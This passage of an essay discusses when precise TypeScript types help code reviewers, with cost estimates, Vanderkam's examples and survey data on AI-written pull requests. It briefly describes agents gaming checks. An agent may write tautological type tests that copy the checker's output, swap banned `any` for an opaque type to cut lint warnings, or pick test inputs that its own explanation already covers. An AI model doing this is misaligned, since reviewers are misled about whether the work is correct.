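If the model picks the test inputs, it may pick only cases that its explanation already covers. A reviewer should add some that have caused trouble before, such as an optional property, a misspelled name, a choice between two paths, and a path whose text isn't known in advance. A few passing samples don't prove that the type is right for every input, but they are better evidence than a fluent explanation.

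Asking a model for inputs on which the type gives a surprising result may be more useful than asking what the type does. If the model suggests an optional `user`, the compiler can confirm or rule out the problem in seconds, whereas a claim that the type handles every path correctly is much harder to check. The compiler is a better source than a model for the result on any one input, so the model is most useful for deciding which inputs to try.

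These tests cover only the type, not the body of `getPath`. The reviewer also needs ordinary tests of the function, even if a model has explained the type.

A reviewer who checks nothing has to trust the explanation as well as the type and the code. This is especially risky when the agent that wrote the type also explains it, because a misunderstanding about optional properties would probably appear in both. The reviewer might then take the match between them as confirmation.

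There is little evidence on how much such assistance helps people. In Gray's Rust experiment, programmers with access to an AI assistant often still failed to find a fault, but they were free to ignore the assistant.

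## Where does a more precise type stop helping a reviewer?

A more precise type stops helping reviewers when they spend more time on it than it saves them elsewhere. That time includes understanding the type and dealing with the consequences of misreading it. A type is worth having for review if

n × s > u + p × c

where *n* is the number of calls that people read, *s* is the time the type saves at each call, *u* is the time it takes to understand the definition, *p* is the chance of misreading it, and *c* is the time a misreading costs. All of these are relative to the simplest type that would do the job.

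### 200 calls and two calls

If `getPath` returns `unknown`, every caller checks the result, and a reviewer has to decide whether each check suits the data. Returning the repaired `PathValue` removes the need to review those checks, but the reviewer then has to understand the type.

These numbers are invented for illustration. `PathValue` saves half a minute per call and takes 20 minutes to understand. The reviewer has a 10% chance of misreading it, and finding and fixing the resulting bug takes three hours, so the expected time lost to misreading is 10% of three hours, or 18 minutes.

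| Illustrative minutes | 200 calls | 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading saved | 100 | 1 |
| Understanding the type | 20 | 20 |
| Expected cost of misreading | 18 | 18 |
| Net result | 62 saved | 37 lost |

With these numbers, the type breaks even at 76 calls. A misreading would probably waste more time if 200 calls depended on the type, but it would have to waste over 13 hours to cancel out the benefit. The number of people who read the definition matters more, because five people spending 20 minutes each on it would use up the entire saving from 200 calls.

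The type also takes time from one reviewer and saves it for others. Whoever reviews the pull request that introduces `PathValue` spends the 20 minutes and may see only two calls. Later reviewers benefit only if someone writes the other 198 calls.

Whether a more precise type helps a reviewer can depend on the alternative it is compared with. For the list-picking function `pick`, a conditional type saves nothing at any call compared with a lookup table, so it isn't worth using even with thousands of calls. But if the generic `get` takes two minutes to understand and has a 1% chance of being misread, its savings make up for both after eight calls.

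The comparison leaves out mistakes that the type prevents. With only two calls, `PathValue` would have to save at least 37 minutes by preventing bugs that `unknown` would let through to break even, which is unlikely because `PathValue` accepts misspelled paths. No study has measured these quantities for real types, so a reviewer has to estimate them. A rough estimate is often enough, because two calls and 200 calls are both far from the break-even point.

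### What changes when an agent writes the type

Writing a type like `PathValue` by hand can take hours. O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. Generics and Type-Level Programming* warns that TypeScript's type language isn't necessarily "intuitive, ergonomic, or pleasant." This effort used to limit how many elaborate types people wrote. A programmer with only two calls to type would usually settle for `unknown`, and one who finished the elaborate type had probably come to understand it.

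An agent can write the same type in about a minute, which removes this limit, but the reviewer still needs 20 minutes to understand it. Agents have less reason than people to stop at a simple type, though it's unclear from the available counts whether they write more elaborate ones.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about reviewing pull requests written largely by AI. They use "reviewability debt" for the work reviewers inherit when a change looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or future owner is unclear. One respondent found it unfair if AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Most respondents (77.8%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

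An unexplained elaborate type may delay a review or prevent it. In the same survey, 46.4% of respondents said they tend to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if it contains unfamiliar code without context or a rationale.

Agents make it easier to replace a type. A reviewer may approve a type they don't like because asking a colleague to throw away an afternoon's work is awkward. An agent can replace the same type with a plain interface in minutes, so the reviewer has little reason to approve it out of politeness.

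### Signs that a type has gone too far

Reviewers can often tell that a type costs too much without estimating any minutes. Dan Vanderkam gives a good example in O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Type Design*, from his book *Effective TypeScript*. The map library Mapbox lets programmers describe the appearance of a map with nested lists. For example, `["+", 1, 2]` adds two numbers, and `["case", [">", 20, 10], "red", "blue"]` gives red if 20 is greater than 10 and blue otherwise. A fairly simple type accepts only lists that begin with a known function name:

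```ts
type FnName = "+" | "-" | "*" | "/" | ">" | "<" | "case" | "rgb";
type Expression = number | string | [FnName, ...any[]];
```

This type catches an unknown function such as `"**"`, but it accepts an `rgb` color with too many values because the part after the comma allows any number of further elements of any type. Vanderkam then writes a more precise version that also checks the number of arguments. It has to be recursive, because an argument can be another expression, and has to list the permitted lengths of a `case` expression (`4 | 6 | 8` and so on up to 16).

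The new version catches the extra color value, but it also rejects valid expressions. In Mapbox, `["-", 12]` means minus 12 and `["+", 1, 2, 3]` adds three numbers, but the type requires exactly two arguments for both functions. Vanderkam had tested the type on a list of valid and invalid expressions he wrote, but the list contained no such cases, so the type passed.

One sign that a type is too elaborate is that it needs its own tests. An interface with two properties doesn't need a test, because its definition already shows everything the test would check. Vanderkam sensibly recommends expanding the tests as types become more complex, but someone has to review those tests too.

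A type may also be too precise to help if the mistake is hard to see from its error messages. If a `case` expression has one result too many, the compiler reports that type `5` is not assignable to type `4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16`. The programmer has to work out that 5 is the length of the list and that the list has an extra element.

A reviewer can also choose a realistic input, write down the type they expect, and compare it with what the checker computes. Most people would predict the type of `get(user, "age")` correctly, but most would at first be wrong about `PathValue` with an optional `user`. If neither the author nor the reviewer can predict the result, they are about to merge a type that neither of them understands.

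Finally, the function may need an escape hatch to satisfy its own return type, as `getPath` does.

Any one of these signs is a good reason to ask for something simpler when a type is used in only two calls, but none is decisive when it is used in hundreds, because its tests and assertions may then be worth reviewing.

Vanderkam compares the problem to the "uncanny valley" in animation, where small flaws become more disturbing as a character becomes more realistic. Programmers trust a precise type and check less themselves than they would with a vague one, so a mistake in the precise type can waste hours of their time and may make them distrust the other types too.

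### Why not trust the checker and skip the type?

If the code compiles, a reviewer can often reasonably save time by not reading a type from an established library that thousands of people use. A new type still needs to be read, because the type checker shows only that the code fits the type, not that the type describes what the team wanted.

For example, suppose that users of a service may change their email address but nothing else about their account. An agent writes this:

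```ts
interface Account { id: string; email: string; balance: number }

type Editable<T> = {
  [K in keyof T as T[K] extends string ? K : never]: T[K]
};

function update(account: Account, changes: Editable<Account>) {
  Object.assign(account, changes);
}
```

`Editable` keeps every string property and removes the rest. This stops callers from changing the balance, but `Editable<Account>` is `{ id: string; email: string }`, so code that changes the account's ID still compiles. If someone later adds a `passwordHash` string to `Account`, it becomes editable too, even though the pull request doesn't touch `Editable` or `update`.

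A reviewer who saw `{ id: string; email: string }` written out would probably ask why `id` was there. In the generated code, `id` appears only in the definition of `Account`, where it is correct.

Most reviewers say they want more than passing checks. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of changes without further explanation, assuming that each change had passed continuous integration. This is the set of automated checks that run on a pull request, and in a TypeScript project it usually includes the type checker. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

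| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring that should not change behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrent code | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The survey had no questions about types. Refactoring is probably the closest match for a pull request that only makes TypeScript types more precise, since neither should change what the program does. Refactoring also had the largest gap between human and AI authors.

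The gap may be exaggerated, because the question about human authors always came first and the one about AI put more emphasis on the need for an explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship. But this matters little for the objection, because only about half of the respondents would readily accept even a person's refactoring just because it passed the checks.

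Reviewers' survey answers may differ from what they do. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed GitHub pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human pull requests, about 14%.

However, they found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Sometimes the only person who looks at a generated type is the one who asked for it, and GitHub's records don't show how closely that person read it.

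### Writing the type out

The simplest repair for `Editable` is to list what users can edit:

```ts
interface EditableAccount { email: string }
interface Account extends EditableAccount { id: string; balance: number }
```

`Account` still has all three properties, and each is declared only once. A programmer who adds `passwordHash` has to put it in one interface or the other, and a reviewer can see which.

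Google's TypeScript style guide, in the copy hosted by the Chromium browser project, allows mapped and conditional types but recommends always using the simplest construct that can express the code. It says a little repetition often causes much less trouble than a complex type does in the long term.

The first reason it gives is that readers have to evaluate such types in their heads, which is especially hard when the definitions are in several files. It also warns that the rules for evaluating these types are underspecified and often change between compiler versions, so code can compile by accident. The types are hardest to understand when they derive something from a complicated type, which is also when they are most powerful. Some tools also handle them badly. For example, an editor's search for uses of a property may miss those in a type made with `Pick`, TypeScript's built-in type for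 selecting properties.

The guide recommends an interface even over `Pick<User, 'favoriteIcecream' | 'favoriteChocolate'>`, which most TypeScript programmers can read easily. Its advice comes from a company with an enormous amount of code, but it cites no measurements. Some details may be out of date, since the copy still refers to TSLint, a linter that its developers have retired.

Writing a type out doesn't help if nobody knows exactly what it should contain. Vanderkam advises preferring an imprecise type to an inaccurate one. His example is GeoJSON, a format for map data, in which a position is a list of numbers. A programmer who has only seen latitudes and longitudes might replace `number[]` with `[number, number]`, a list of exactly two. But GeoJSON also allows a third number for elevation, so anyone whose data includes elevations gets errors for correct code. They may get around the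 errors with type assertions or `any` and end up with less checking than before.

The looser type also helps a reviewer because its gaps are visible. `number[]` clearly doesn't specify how many numbers there are, and `unknown` doesn't specify anything about the value. An inaccurate type looks as if it leaves nothing to check.

### Generating simple types

Sometimes a program really does need a precise type for hundreds of paths, and nobody wants to write them by hand. Vanderkam's *Item 58*, also from *Effective TypeScript*, recommends generating code as an alternative to complex types. For `getPath`, a short script could read the definition of the program's data and produce a table:

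```ts
interface DataPaths {
  "user.name": string;
  "user.age": number;
}

function getPath<P extends keyof DataPaths>(data: Data, path: P): DataPaths[P]
```

The signature now has the same form as the generic `get` signature. A misspelled path causes an error at the call, and a reviewer can find the type of any path with a text search. The script does what `PathValue` did, but it is an ordinary program that can be stepped through in a debugger. This works for an application whose data types are already defined, but not for a library, which can't list the paths of objects that its users haven't defined yet.

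The table could become outdated when the data changes. Vanderkam solves this by running the generator in continuous integration and using `git diff` to check that the result matches the table in the project. The reviewer still has to trust the generator, and the function body still needs its own tests.

Many projects can use existing generators because they already have a schema, which is a description of their data. In one of Vanderkam's examples, a tool reads the schema of a web service for posting comments and produces an interface with three text properties, `body`, `postId` and `title`. When a pull request changes the schema, the interface changes just as simply, and a reviewer can compare the two.

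Vanderkam supports the claim that this improves accuracy with another GeoJSON example. Types based only on the data he had seen gave every shape coordinates. When he replaced them with published types based on the official specification, the compiler flagged code that would crash on a collection of shapes, which has no coordinates of its own. The example is a convincing reason to base types on an authoritative source, but it is weaker evidence for generating them, because the better types came from DefinitelyTyped, where people usually write types by hand.

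### Testing and naming what remains

If an elaborate type is worth keeping, tests can reduce the risk of misreading it. The test for `Editable` follows from the requirement:

```ts
type Test = Assert<Equal<Editable<Account>, { email: string }>>;
```

It fails because the computed type also contains `id`, and it will fail again if the team fixes this incorrectly and someone later adds a `passwordHash`.

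Tests can also document behavior that few readers would guess. 2ality's *Mapped types in TypeScript* (2025) uses them to show that a mapped type normally turns a list into another list, but produces an object if it renames the properties with `as`. When such a type is applied to a list of two elements, the expected result in the test includes properties called `push` and `join`, which are methods of every JavaScript list. `Editable` uses `as`, so it would have the same problem with a list.

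A test is useful only if its expected result comes from the requirement. An agent could instead copy whatever the checker computes, such as `{ id: string; email: string }`, and the test would pass. A respondent to Rahman's survey stopped skimming generated tests for a similar reason, complaining that AI often writes tautological tests. A reviewer should read a type test's expected result before the type itself.

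Naming an intermediate step can help as well. Suppose the agent had called its mapped type `TextProperties` and then written:

```ts
type EditableAccount = TextProperties<Account>;
```

This line shows the mistaken assumption that what users can edit is the same as what happens to be text. Vanderkam recommends naming types for what they are instead of how a program computes them. That suits `EditableAccount`, which the rest of the program uses, but a reviewer learns more about a step inside the computation from a name that describes the step.

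Names are also easy to get wrong, and a misleading name may be worse than none, as it was for the programmers who worked with wrong type names in an unfamiliar library. No study appears to have tested whether named steps or type tests help people review elaborate types.

### Limiting where elaborate types can appear

Lint rules can enforce part of this automatically. ESLint, the standard linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, lets a team forbid any pattern in the structure of the code. With the typescript-eslint parser, this setting rejects a conditional type inside another conditional type:

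```js
"no-restricted-syntax": ["error", "TSConditionalType TSConditionalType"]
```

The nesting limit would reject `PathValue` but accept a single test such as `Describe`. It would also miss `Innermost`, which has only one test but calls itself, and `Editable`, whose mistake has nothing to do with nesting. An agent could satisfy the limit by moving the inner test into a separate type, which might make the type easier to read or might only spread the same computation over more lines. The limit is therefore most useful for flagging types for review, with exceptions for those a person has approved.

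A team could also turn the rule off in one directory and require specific people to approve any change there. The usual defence of elaborate library types would then apply, because many callers would benefit while only a few reviewers would need to understand each type. Application code could use the types but not define new ones.

Some reviewers already want similar rules for generated code in general. When Rahman and colleagues asked for one change to team guidelines, 15.2% of the 171 usable answers proposed sending risky changes to the responsible experts or other stakeholders, and 14.0% proposed keeping generated changes narrow or splitting them into stages. A third wanted evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback plan for a database migration. For an elaborate type, this might be a few type tests, the number of calls that need the type, and the simplest alternative the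 author rejected. These proposals show what reviewers want but not whether it works.

Teams can give agents the same rules before they write any code. One of the respondents' suggestions was to update an agent's instruction files whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. For types, an instruction could be:

A conditional or mapped type is justified only if an interface, a union or a lookup table cannot give callers the same information. The pull request should list the calls that need the conditional or mapped type.

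Ready-made instructions exist too. skills.sh's *imprecise over inaccurate* and skills.sh's *codegen over complex types* turn Vanderkam's advice into skills for agents. The code-generation skill had only six weekly installs, and neither page shows an evaluation. Even advice in favor of simplicity can introduce unfamiliar notation. The skill on imprecise types starts with `string` as the type of a color, then recommends this as better:

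```ts
type Color = "red" | "blue" | (string & {});
```

The TypeScript type `"red" | "blue" | (string & {})` accepts any text, just like `string`, but lets an editor suggest "red" and "blue". The `& {}` is necessary because the checker would otherwise simplify the whole type to `string` and lose the suggestions. The suggestions may help people who write calls, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trick has to look it up and gains nothing from it.

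### Why banning `any` may move the problem

Many teams have mechanical rules against bypassing the type checker but leave elaborate types to people's judgment. Under Chromium's copy of Google's TypeScript style guide, for example, using `any` causes a lint warning. The guide also forbids comments that suppress compiler errors, such as `@ts-ignore`, but it only recommends limits on mapped and conditional types.

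People can usually follow both kinds of rules, but an agent that works until the checks pass gets an error for every `any` and none for a recursive conditional type. If it replaces one with the other, the number of lint warnings falls and the project looks safer. But instead of an obvious gap, the reviewer now has a type that takes 20 minutes to understand and may be wrong. A text search can find every `any`, but it can't find a mistake like the one in `Editable`. The experiment with four combinations of settings would test whether agents really respond to a ban this way.

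Google's guide reduces the pressure by letting a programmer who wants to write `any` provide a more specific type, use `unknown`, or suppress the lint warning and explain why. A team that bans `any` for agents could keep all three options and tell the agent to prefer `unknown` to a conditional type when no simple type is accurate. For a function like `getPath` with two callers, the reviewer would then read two short runtime tests.
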